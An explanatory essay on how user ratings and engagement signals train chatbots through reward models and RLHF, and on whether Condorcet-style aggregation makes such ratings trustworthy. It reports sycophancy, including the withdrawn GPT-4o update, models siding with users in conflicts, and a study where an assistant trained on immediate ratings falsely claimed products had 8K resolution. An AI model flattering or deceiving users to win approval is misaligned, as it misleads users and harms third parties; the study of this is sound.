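# When aggregated user feedback converges on good model behavior

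## How user ratings become model behavior, and the argument for trusting them

User feedback consists of the signals people give about a product while using it. For an AI chatbot, these include thumbs up and thumbs down, emoji reactions, votes between two answers, and behavior not meant as a rating, such as coming back the next day. Companies gather these signals from very large numbers of people and use them to train models and to decide which version to release. Both uses shift models toward whatever users reward. Whether that is good behavior depends on what users can tell about a response when they rate it and on what training does with their ratings.

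### Kinds of user feedback

The simplest form of user rating is the thumbs up or thumbs down that many chatbots offer under each response, which rates that response by itself. Other interfaces use pairwise comparison, where the user judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better (the prompt is the user's message together with any conversation before it). ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses side by side and asks them to choose one. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) calls this feature comparison mode. Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, uses the same format and also accepts a tie.

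Companies can also infer approval from what people do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, lists whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes as one signal. A reply counts in the model's favor, though people also reply to complain. Such measures of use, including clicks, time spent, replies and return visits, are called engagement. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor train a coding model on users' responses to it. They use signals closer to the outcome, tracking whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user comes back dissatisfied.

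Users also give feedback in their replies. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 percent of messages, the user was trying again with a correction or clarification, while 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction.

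User feedback differs from the judgments of annotators, whom AI companies pay to judge model responses under written guidelines. Annotation is slow and expensive. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 for some six weeks of deliveries, with the early batches the most likely to be discarded. But companies have more control over annotation, because they can give annotators detailed instructions, include test questions with known answers, and repeat a question to see whether the answer changes. Users get no instructions and have no obligation to answer carefully, and Cai and Li point out that companies cannot include test questions because users choose their own. However, users know the situation they are asking about. Someone who asks for help with a letter to a landlord knows the landlord, unlike an annotator who reads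 the same exchange.

When someone in either group votes for response A over response B, the vote records only that A looked better to them, not that A is correct. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong.

### From a click to a changed model

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot on a single kind of reaction, the heart that users can add to a response by pressing and holding it. About one response in a thousand receives a heart.

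The company first logs the rating and the text it applies to. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs up or down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for business products. Anthropic does not train on those conversations by default, but when a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years, without the user's ID, and may train on it.

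Engineers next train a reward model on the ratings to predict how people would rate a response. Its score then guides the chatbot's further training, which produces too many new responses to wait for users to rate each one. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the response, and a label of 1 if the response received a heart or 0 if it did not. Because hearts are rare, the team raised their share of the examples to 10 percent. A 0 usually means that the user read the response and moved on, so it should not be taken as disapproval. The reward model therefore learned to predict what prompts people to send a heart, which is not quite the same as what they think is good.

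Votes between two responses call for a different calculation. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a number, its reward r, and derives the expected vote from the difference between two rewards. In the form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each response gets half the votes. If A's reward exceeds B's by 0.5, A gets about 62 percent. Training a reward model starts from the votes and adjusts the rewards until the formula fits the votes as closely as possible. Each reward is a single number, so the reward for an accurate but curt reply reflects both its accuracy and its curtness.

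According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and an update makes ChatGPT more likely to produce high-scoring responses and less likely to produce low-scoring ones. Training a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers can combine users' ratings with other signals. Han and colleagues weighted a helpfulness score at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3, both based on annotators' judgments. They then added the heart score at a weight of 0.1 in one version of the chatbot and 0.3 in another. Nie and colleagues were more cautious with user signals, which they found noisy even after heavy filtering. They took their main reward from annotators' comparisons and ended up using only two user signals, thumbs up and continued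 conversation, to help select training examples.

Engineers also limit how far training changes the model by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's responses depart from what it would have produced at the start of training. One reason for it is that the reward model was trained only on ratings of fairly ordinary responses, so its scores for strange ones are unreliable. With the penalty, training mostly makes high-scoring responses more common and low-scoring ones rarer among those the starting model might already have written. The heavier the penalty, the less the reward changes the model. Optimization pressure means how hard training or selection pushes a model toward high-scoring responses.

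Last, the company compares candidate versions in live use through an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions and measures how they react. Han and colleagues gave each of their three versions at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the lower weight on the heart score and by 28 percent with the higher, compared with the version trained without that score. In absolute terms the larger gain is small, from about 10 hearts per 10,000 responses to about 13. Across ten other versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. This is strong evidence that the reward model can predict hearts, but it isn't evidence that the model can predict anything else.

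Ratings can influence which version of a model is released, even if they never enter its training. OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side votes and patterns of use when it tests a candidate version on a small number of users. The winning version goes out to everyone, people rate its responses, and the cycle repeats. Cursor can ship a new version every five hours. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions and released the last eight publicly. Seven of those eight raised engagement in week-long tests.

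### Sycophancy

A reward based on approval goes up whenever people approve, whatever their reason. This is why people worry about sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction or disagreement. Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot to polish a loan application that gives the profit margin on a jacket bought for $80 and sold for $100 as 25 percent. The margin is 20 percent; 25 percent is the markup. A sycophantic reply tidies the prose and compliments the owner on a healthy margin instead of correcting the figure.

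The owner might well give the compliment a higher rating. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model markedly sycophantic. The changes in that update included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But an owner about to meet a loan officer also has a good reason to prefer the correction, and over many such conversations corrections might earn better ratings than compliments.

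### The argument for trusting the crowd

To trust the crowd, then, one need not believe that users never reward flattery. It is enough to believe that such errors wash out. Spelled out in full, the reasoning has five premises:

1. For each choice between responses, one response is better, independently of how people vote.
2. Raters favor the better response more often than not.
3. Raters' errors do not share causes.
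4. The people who rate, and the method of combining their ratings, fairly represent the people whom the model affects.
5. Premises 1 to 4 still hold for the responses that training on ratings produces.

Therefore, with enough ratings, training converges on good behavior.

Premise 1 supplies a standard of correctness by holding that what makes one response better than another doesn't depend on the vote. Without such a standard, saying the crowd was right could mean only that most users voted the same way. Premises 2 and 3 are essentially the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic result about majority votes that *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) applies to AI systems. Together they let mistakes cancel. If one user misreads a sentence and another taps the wrong thumb, the mistakes are unrelated, so they are as likely to offset each other as to add up. With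 enough votes, a modest tendency to favor the better response then becomes visible in the total. Cai and Li treat carelessness similarly. In their model, a wholly inattentive user tosses a coin between the two responses, which weakens the signal without reversing it.

Premise 4 is needed because a vote can accurately reflect what suits the voters and still neglect everyone else. The premise covers both who rates and how their ratings are combined. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that fitting a single reward to people who disagree is already a way of reconciling their judgments. A company that trains one reward model on everyone's votes has therefore adopted a voting rule, whether or not anyone there saw it that way.

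As for premise 5, users rate responses they have already seen, but training uses those ratings to produce new responses, chosen because they score well. Users who judged the old responses reliably may judge the new ones less reliably.

The argument for trusting user ratings is appealing partly because they cost the company next to nothing, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes the user only a second. Jin and colleagues observe that annotation data grows with the labeling budget, whereas user conversations grow with use of the product. Even at one heart per thousand responses, a hundred million responses yield about 100,000 hearts. The argument also appeals on principle, because the ratings come from the people the product is for. Han and colleagues complain that ordinary RLHF fits a model to preferences that researchers have defined, when the aim should be to serve the people who talk to it.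 Jackson and colleagues put the optimistic case most bluntly, writing that if the reward truly captures what users want, then optimizing for it "by definition, leads to a better model".

There is also some evidence that users notice what a model misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a response, and had two models revise each response, both with and without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the objection and 70 percent without it. The smaller model did so in 53 and 26 percent. Part of that gap is unsurprising because a revision counted as a success if it addressed the objection, even if the objection was wrong. They also planted known errors in 2,000 responses. Feedback on these errors raised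 the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent and the smaller model's from 42.7 to 77.9 percent. But a model that knew about the error wrote that feedback, so the result is good evidence that accurate complaints help and little evidence of how often users make them. Written complaints also contain much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

Before running the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to discard the objections that reflected only one person's wishes. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model classified only 47.9 percent of the objections as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest may accurately report what those users wanted, but they don't show which answer would be better for anyone else.

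## What a rating would have to be right about

Premise 1 allows the better response to depend on who is asking, as with the user who wanted a vegan pasta recipe. But "better" has several meanings, and nobody can tell from a thumbs-up which one the user meant.

### Four senses of "good"

A response can be good in at least four senses:

- It pleases the user now.
- The user would endorse it after seeing how things turned out.
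- It is true, or it works.
- It is good for people other than the user.

Suppose a user wants a poem to read aloud at a colleague's retirement party and has to choose between a teasing version and a solemn one. If the poem were only for the user, its quality would depend almost entirely on whether the user liked it, and the rating could hardly be mistaken. But this poem also has to work as a speech, and either version can fail at that even though neither is true or false. The user may love a joke about the colleague's age when rating the poem, then see it hurt the colleague at the party and wish they had picked the solemn version.

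A tax question has a right answer. Suppose a freelancer asks whether she can deduct the full price of a laptop that she also uses for films and games, and the law allows only the share she uses for work. A reply that tells her to deduct everything would please her, but it would be wrong. She may never find out, because the tax office may not check her return. She would then remember the reply as advice that saved her money, while other taxpayers covered the shortfall.

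Advice about a quarrel is harder to judge. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his partner is furious with him for missing her birthday dinner to finish some work, and he likes the reply because it takes his side. Whether he would still endorse it a year later depends partly on the reply, since it may convince him that he did nothing wrong, and if the couple breaks up, he may then blame her. What happened that evening is a matter of fact, but nobody can look up who was to blame. His partner also has as much at stake as he does, but she doesn't get to rate the advice.

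*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, all old by now, on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the writer in 42 percent of the cases in which the forum's top comment had blamed the writer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) needs no outside verdict, because it checks whether a model clears both people when it hears the same conflict from each side. If the model clears both, they may both leave satisfied even though the two judgments are inconsistent.

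Such advice also affects people outside the conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic advice weakened people's intentions to act considerately in a conflict. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of a neutral chatbot. Feeling understood accounted for more than half of this small effect, and it is also a likely reason to give a thumbs-up.

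Finally, suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a fake payslip to show a landlord, and the chatbot refuses. The refusal annoys him and doesn't do what he asked. He may never come to appreciate it, especially if he gets the payslip elsewhere and then gets the flat. The refusal is good because it protects the landlord and honest applicants. If every tenant who made this request voted on the refusal, a large majority would vote against it, even if none of them were mistaken about what they wanted.

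If "good" means pleasing, ratings are nearly always right, because users are rating how pleased they are. But then the argument for trusting the crowd shows only that training on ratings makes a model pleasing, which can do the user little good later on. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots that sought a relationship with the user lifted people's mood during conversations by 2.53 percentage points more than chatbots that avoided one. The lift faded over repeated conversations and brought no improvement in psychosocial health. To show that a model is good in a more valuable sense, a rating has to be right about things the user often can't see from the chat.

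### A standard that exists before the vote

A jury theorem compares votes with a fact that is independent of the voting. In a criminal trial, that fact is whether the defendant did it, which doesn't depend on how many jurors there are, what they say to each other or how the court counts their votes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the reliance on such correctness facts the central philosophical commitment of these theorems. The facts can be logical, empirical or normative. The freelancer's question fits this requirement well because the answer depends on what the law allows and how much she uses the laptop for work.

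Critics object that matters of taste and morals have no facts for a rating to be right about. Preferring the teasing poem to the solemn one may simply express a desire. If so, people who disagree about the poems haven't made errors that a large vote could cancel. Philosophers have long disputed whether there are facts about who was to blame for a quarrel.

Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that jury theorems don't need moral facts independent of human beings. A standard that a society has constructed is enough, as long as it exists before the vote. For example, people invented the spelling of "necessary", yet a writer can get it wrong, and so could a majority of writers. A community's expectations about birthdays and apologies might work the same way.

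Cheng and colleagues can use a forum's verdict as the standard for ratings of a chatbot's answers, even though a crowd produced it, because the verdict exists before anyone rates those answers. The forum's own votes can't be checked against the verdict, because it consists of those votes. It also remains the verdict of one community, and readers of another forum might have blamed someone else.

Ratings on matters of taste could have something to be right about if we defined the better poem as the one most users would like. That fact exists before any particular group votes, and more votes give a better estimate of it. But this turns the jury into an opinion poll and brings back the first sense of "good". It also means that the minority who wanted a solemn poem get the teasing one.

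Dietrich and Spiekermann think the problem in political settings is often an ambiguous question rather than a missing fact. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Thumbs-up buttons are vaguer, since they usually come with no question. Researchers can ask more specific questions. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had expert raters rank the same four pieces of advice twice, once for which was best overall and once for the long-term impact if the person followed it for several months.

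### When behavior misreports preferences

Engagement raises a further difficulty because it records what people do but not what they think of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host concludes that the guest would like more, when the guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in their model tries to make its users happy but can observe only their behavior.

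The model divides each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". The user goes through a feed one item at a time. While system 2 is interested, each item has an average value of v to it and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once its interest has run out, it wants to leave. But each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1, which then moves on to the next item before system 2 can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The expected length of a session, T, and its expected net value to system 2, S, are:

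T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wants on reflection, and the second covers the items the user wants only on impulse. If S would be negative, the user stays away.

Let v be 2, W be 1, q be 0.8 and p be 0. The user looks at five items on average and gets a net value of 5. Suppose a new version of the feed lengthens the session to eight items. If it holds the user's considered interest for longer (q = 0.875), the net value rises to 8. If it is only harder to put down (p = 0.75), the net value falls to 2. A company that measures only session length sees the same improvement in both cases. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, the net value falls to zero when sessions reach ten items, and beyond that point its most engaged user abruptly quits.

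The same ambiguity affects a chatbot company that counts continued conversation as approval. Return visits should be somewhat better evidence, because in the model system 2 decides whether to visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at both measures, since longer sessions with fewer visitors point to moreishness, and adding satisfaction surveys. The model doesn't include a thumbs-up button. Pressing one is more deliberate than scrolling, but people can still do it on impulse.

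The model also depends on a judgment about what "good" means. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, although someone who enjoys the chips isn't wrong about enjoying them. This assumption is reasonable if the aim is to serve people in ways they would endorse, but it can't be inferred from their behavior.

### Ratings without a settled preference

Some ratings may not reflect a stable preference. In *Position*, a paper on the data used for RLHF, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They found similar behavior among annotators. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In the PluriHarms dataset, where annotators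 rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100, one gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

To measure this more broadly, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

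inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that annotator's ratings were drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across randomly chosen requests. A lower ratio means the annotator rates requests on that theme more consistently. Most annotators averaged below 1. These averages correlated at −0.65 with annotators' mean harm ratings, so the less consistent annotators tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did.

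Including these less consistent annotators lowers the average harm rating, whereas errors from random carelessness would average out. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11.

However, the ratio compares ratings of different requests, not repeated ratings of the same one. An annotator who thinks some questions about privacy are harmless and others dangerous will have a higher ratio than one who judges them all dangerous. A higher ratio may therefore partly reflect discernment rather than inconsistency, and the correlation doesn't show that the stricter annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward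 model.

Even a consistent annotator may measure something the company didn't intend, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "comforting". Still, the findings don't imply that ratings are generally meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Users may also have firmer preferences than annotators, since they are asking about their own problems. The safest conclusion is that a rating is evidence of a preference, but weaker evidence when the same person would answer differently tomorrow or if asked in different words.

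### Telling bias from quality

Even a user with firm preferences can misjudge how well a response served them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examine whether an observer could detect such a bias from the user's choices alone. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly among several options, each with its own probability of success, and learns from experience which to prefer. An unbiased user sees every outcome as it is. A biased user recognizes a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v (here a probability, not the value of an item). An option whose true success rate is μ then appears to have a success rate of:

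ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a chatbot's confidence leads a user to mistake half of its failures for successes, while the user still recognizes every success. If the chatbot is right 40 percent of the time, it will seem right 70 percent of the time. This user will behave just like an unbiased user whose chatbot really is right 70 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the two users start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, no method based only on their choices can do better than guessing which user is which, no matter how many choices are collected.

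Here the bias is the same for every option. As long as u is greater than v, the best option still looks best, so a company that only wants to rank responses could tolerate the bias. But the same reasoning applies if the bias differs between options. A warm reply's failures may be harder to notice than a blunt one's, so the worse response can rank higher, and no one could tell from the choices.

With confirmation bias, by contrast, people discount an option's failures more heavily the more they already believe in it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an experimenter can expose this bias by making a favored option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two became easy to distinguish after 16 rounds if the experimenter also dictated the choices, and after 27 if the user chose freely. No company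 could treat its customers this way, and Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. It remains an open question whether anyone could detect confirmation bias just by watching choices.

These results come from theory and simulation, without human participants, and they assume an observer who sees only users' choices. Real companies also see what users write. In another simulation, an observer who saw both choices and true outcomes could tell biased users from unbiased ones. This suggests collecting information about outcomes rather than just more ratings.

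### Rating after the outcome

One way to do so is to ask for the rating later, when the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant knows the features of three products, and the shopper has to ask about them. The study compared a version of the assistant trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation with one trained on hindsight ratings, given after the shopper had learned whether the product met their requirement. During training, a larger language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings.

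Liang and colleagues also calculated each decision's true value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while true value fell. In one example, the assistant told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did.

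The researchers then recruited 200 people to try assistants trained in these two ways, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement they had been given, and participants rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

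| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants look equally good on immediate ratings. A company that relied on those ratings would have no reason to prefer the one that left its customers much better off.

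Hindsight ratings help because the assistant's words can't change the outcome of a given purchase. Praising a television raises the shopper's hopes but doesn't give it 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even for an inaccurate simulator, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said. The assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, although a poor simulator could still reward bad advice.

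The study is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in quality, but it tests the repair under favorable conditions. Training relied on simulated outcomes and simulated ratings, and the assistants were small models that are now old. The researchers assigned the human participants their shopping requirements. It is also unusually easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution. A simulator that included tax law could show the freelancer her mistake, but a real follow-up survey might reach her before the tax office did. For the quarrel, the simulator would have to predict how a particular partner would react over several months.

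Collecting the rating later doesn't help with the refusal. The true value that Liang and colleagues calculate covers only what happens to the shopper, and a later rating from the tenant would likewise cover only what happened to him. He could know how things turned out and still wish the chatbot had made the payslip. To find out whether the refusal was good for the landlord, a company would need information from someone other than the user.

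## What large numbers of ratings can and cannot correct

Even when there is a correct rating, users can get it wrong. Premises 2 and 3 rest on the hope that enough ratings will make up for such mistakes. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet formalized this idea in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people vote between two options, one of which is correct, and the majority wins. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the theorem has two premises:

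- Independence: knowing which voters are right gives no clue to whether any other voter is right.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than 1/2.

It has two conclusions:

- The probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group.
- As the group grows without limit, that probability approaches 1.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Under the two premises, each vote is like a toss of a coin that lands on the correct side with probability p. With more votes, the share that are correct is likely to be closer to p. Since p exceeds one half by a fixed amount, the majority can be wrong only if that share falls short of p by at least that amount, and the probability of this shrinks toward zero as the number of votes grows.

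Adding two voters to the group shows why each increase in size helps. They change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both vote for the other side. They are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one, by a ratio of p to 1 − p. With p at 0.51, they correct 51 wrong majorities for every 49 right ones they overturn, and this small advantage accumulates as more pairs are added.

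If 10,001 voters each have a competence of 0.51, about 5,101 of them vote correctly on average, and a majority needs 5,001. The standard deviation of the number of correct votes is √(10,001 × 0.51 × 0.49), or about 50. The majority is wrong only when the count falls about two standard deviations or more below its average, which happens about 2 percent of the time. By symmetry, at a competence of 0.49 the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time.

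In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) calculated the probabilities for competences of 0.51 and 0.60 in groups of up to 1,001. The other entries below follow from the same mathematics.

| Competence | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 47% | 42% | 26% | 2% |
| 0.51 | 53% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

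Adding voters makes a majority vote more reliable when each voter is right more than half the time, and less reliable when each is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 49% of the time, a single voter chosen at random is far more reliable than the majority vote of ten thousand.

The votes don't show which side that is. Goodin points out in later work that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, its average competence must be about 0.60 or about 0.40, and we still have to decide which. A company that sees 60 percent of users choose one kind of response has the same problem. One reason for optimism, according to Dietrich and Spiekermann, is that people who discover they are usually wrong can reverse their judgments and become usually right. But the freelancer who deducted the whole laptop may never make that discovery.

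### Unequal voters and more than two options

Condorcet's competence premise requires voters to be equally good judges, and users are not. His limit result still holds if the group's average competence settles at some value above one half, even if many individual voters are worse than a coin toss. But if the average keeps falling toward one half, Dietrich and Spiekermann explain, even a huge majority can end up no more reliable than a coin toss.

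The first conclusion fails more easily, because a larger group can be less reliable than a smaller one. Suppose one voter is right 80 percent of the time, and two others who are each right 55 percent of the time join her. The majority of the three is right only 70 percent of the time, because the newcomers can outvote her. It would take about 60 such newcomers for the majority to be as reliable as she was alone.

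The risk of adding weak judges to a few strong ones is smaller for user feedback than for a committee, because a company with more ratings has usually drawn more people from much the same pool. If each larger group is a fresh random draw from a pool of voters who are all better than chance, reliability increases with size. The risk returns when a product spreads from specialists to people who know less about what they are asking.

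A voting rule can also give better judges more weight. The best weight for independent voters is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), so the voter at 0.80 would count for about seven voters at 0.55, and someone below one half would count negatively. Companies rarely know p for each rater, but they can try to estimate something similar. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe reward models that add a reliability parameter, β, for each annotator:

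P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

An annotator with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. A single β can't describe someone who judges recipes well and tax advice badly, so some newer versions let it vary with the kind of question. A model that has only votes can estimate a person's reliability only from how well their votes match everyone else's, so when most people make the same mistake, the few who avoid it will look unreliable.

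The theorem also extends beyond two options. List and Goodin prove that if voters choose independently, and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely to get the most votes, and the probability that it does approaches 1 as the group grows. The result holds even if each voter is wrong more than half the time. For example, if each voter has a 0.40 probability of choosing the correct option and probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 of choosing the two wrong ones, the correct option wins outright 41 percent of the time among 11 voters and 96.5 percent among 1,001.

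This is encouraging for an interface that shows several drafts at once. But each user must be more likely to choose the right draft than any single wrong one, not just more likely than the average wrong one. If each user has a 0.40 probability of choosing an especially attractive wrong draft and a 0.35 probability of choosing the right one, a large crowd will almost certainly choose the wrong draft.

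### From votes on a question to votes on traits

The shop owner's loan application will probably get only one rating, from the owner, whereas a jury casts many votes on one question. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the training of reward models with an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, each rater sees only a few, and few raters see any given one. The reward model also has to score responses that nobody has rated.

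A jury theorem about 10,001 votes on one response therefore says little about user feedback. The crowd appears only when the reward model pools votes from different conversations, which it does by finding what the responses have in common. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of a response's traits:

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × agreement + w₃ × length

Here agreement means agreement with the user. Liu and colleagues show that fitting this kind of reward to pairwise votes is logistic regression, an ordinary statistical procedure, on the differences between the two responses' traits. Anything the two responses share cancels out, so if both are accurate and one is longer, the vote is evidence only about the weight on length. Votes about a recipe and a tax return can therefore count toward the same weight. Real reward models use thousands of unnamed numerical features (4,096 in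 one version of Meta's Llama model), and training adjusts the features as well as the weights, but votes are pooled on the same principle.

A few recognizable traits can account for much of what a reward model learns. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a model to label the traits of responses in Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, then predicted people's choices from those labels alone. The predictions were right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive traits.

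Condorcet's theorem has a counterpart for pooled votes, which concerns these weights. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that if the true reward is a weighted sum of this kind and votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the standard estimate of the weights converges on the true ones. But the true weights here are the ones that produced the votes, so if users like agreement for its own sake, the estimate converges on a positive weight for agreement.

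A reward model also differs from a jury in that it keeps the margin of the vote. A jury gives the same verdict whether it splits 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 51 percent preference means a difference in reward of 0.04, and a 99 percent preference means a difference of 4.6. These margins matter when traits conflict. Suppose users choose the accurate response 55 percent of the time when two responses differ only in accuracy, and the agreeing response 60 percent of the time when they differ only in agreement. The weights are then about 0.20 for accuracy and 0.41 for agreement. Most users favor the accurate response when only accuracy differs, so with enough votes the majority verdict is certain to favor it too. But when the shop owner's chatbot has to choose between an accurate correction and an agreeable compliment, the compliment gets the higher reward, 0.41 compared with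 0.20.

Whether the size of a majority should count depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgments, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. Coyne thinks Condorcet's reasoning may justify a simple majority verdict when raters supply evidence about an objective fact, such as whether a statement is true. When they supply evidence about a community's standards, the share of people on each side is part of what the company wants to know. If raters have authority, the choice of voting rule is a question of fairness, which a theorem about accuracy can't settle. A reward model that preserves the size of the majority treats all of these cases the same way.

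Pooling can also combine conversations in which a trait is good with others in which it is bad. Agreeing with the shop owner, for example, is right only if the owner has calculated the margin correctly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences in favor of validation often came where agreement was appropriate. A reward model that can distinguish valid claims from invalid ones could learn from such votes to reward agreement mainly when it is appropriate. A model that can't will learn an average weight for agreement and apply it even when the owner is wrong.

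### Random error and shared bias

At a country fair in 1906, the English scientist Francis Galton collected visitors' guesses of the weight of an ox. The middle guess was within 0.8 percent of the truth, although many individual guesses were far off. Some were too high and others too low, and nothing seems to have pushed most of them in the same direction. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat the averaging of estimates as a jury theorem in its own right, which requires the individual estimates to be correct on average. If every visitor had seen the ox through the same magnifying glass, a larger crowd would have become more certain of the wrong weight.

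User ratings can go wrong in both ways, so it helps to divide each rating into three parts:

rating = quality + shared bias + noise

Noise, such as that from slips of the thumb, moods and misread sentences, differs from user to user and averages zero. Shared bias moves everyone's rating of a response in the same direction. Averaging n independent ratings reduces the standard deviation of the noise from s to s/√n but leaves the shared bias unchanged.

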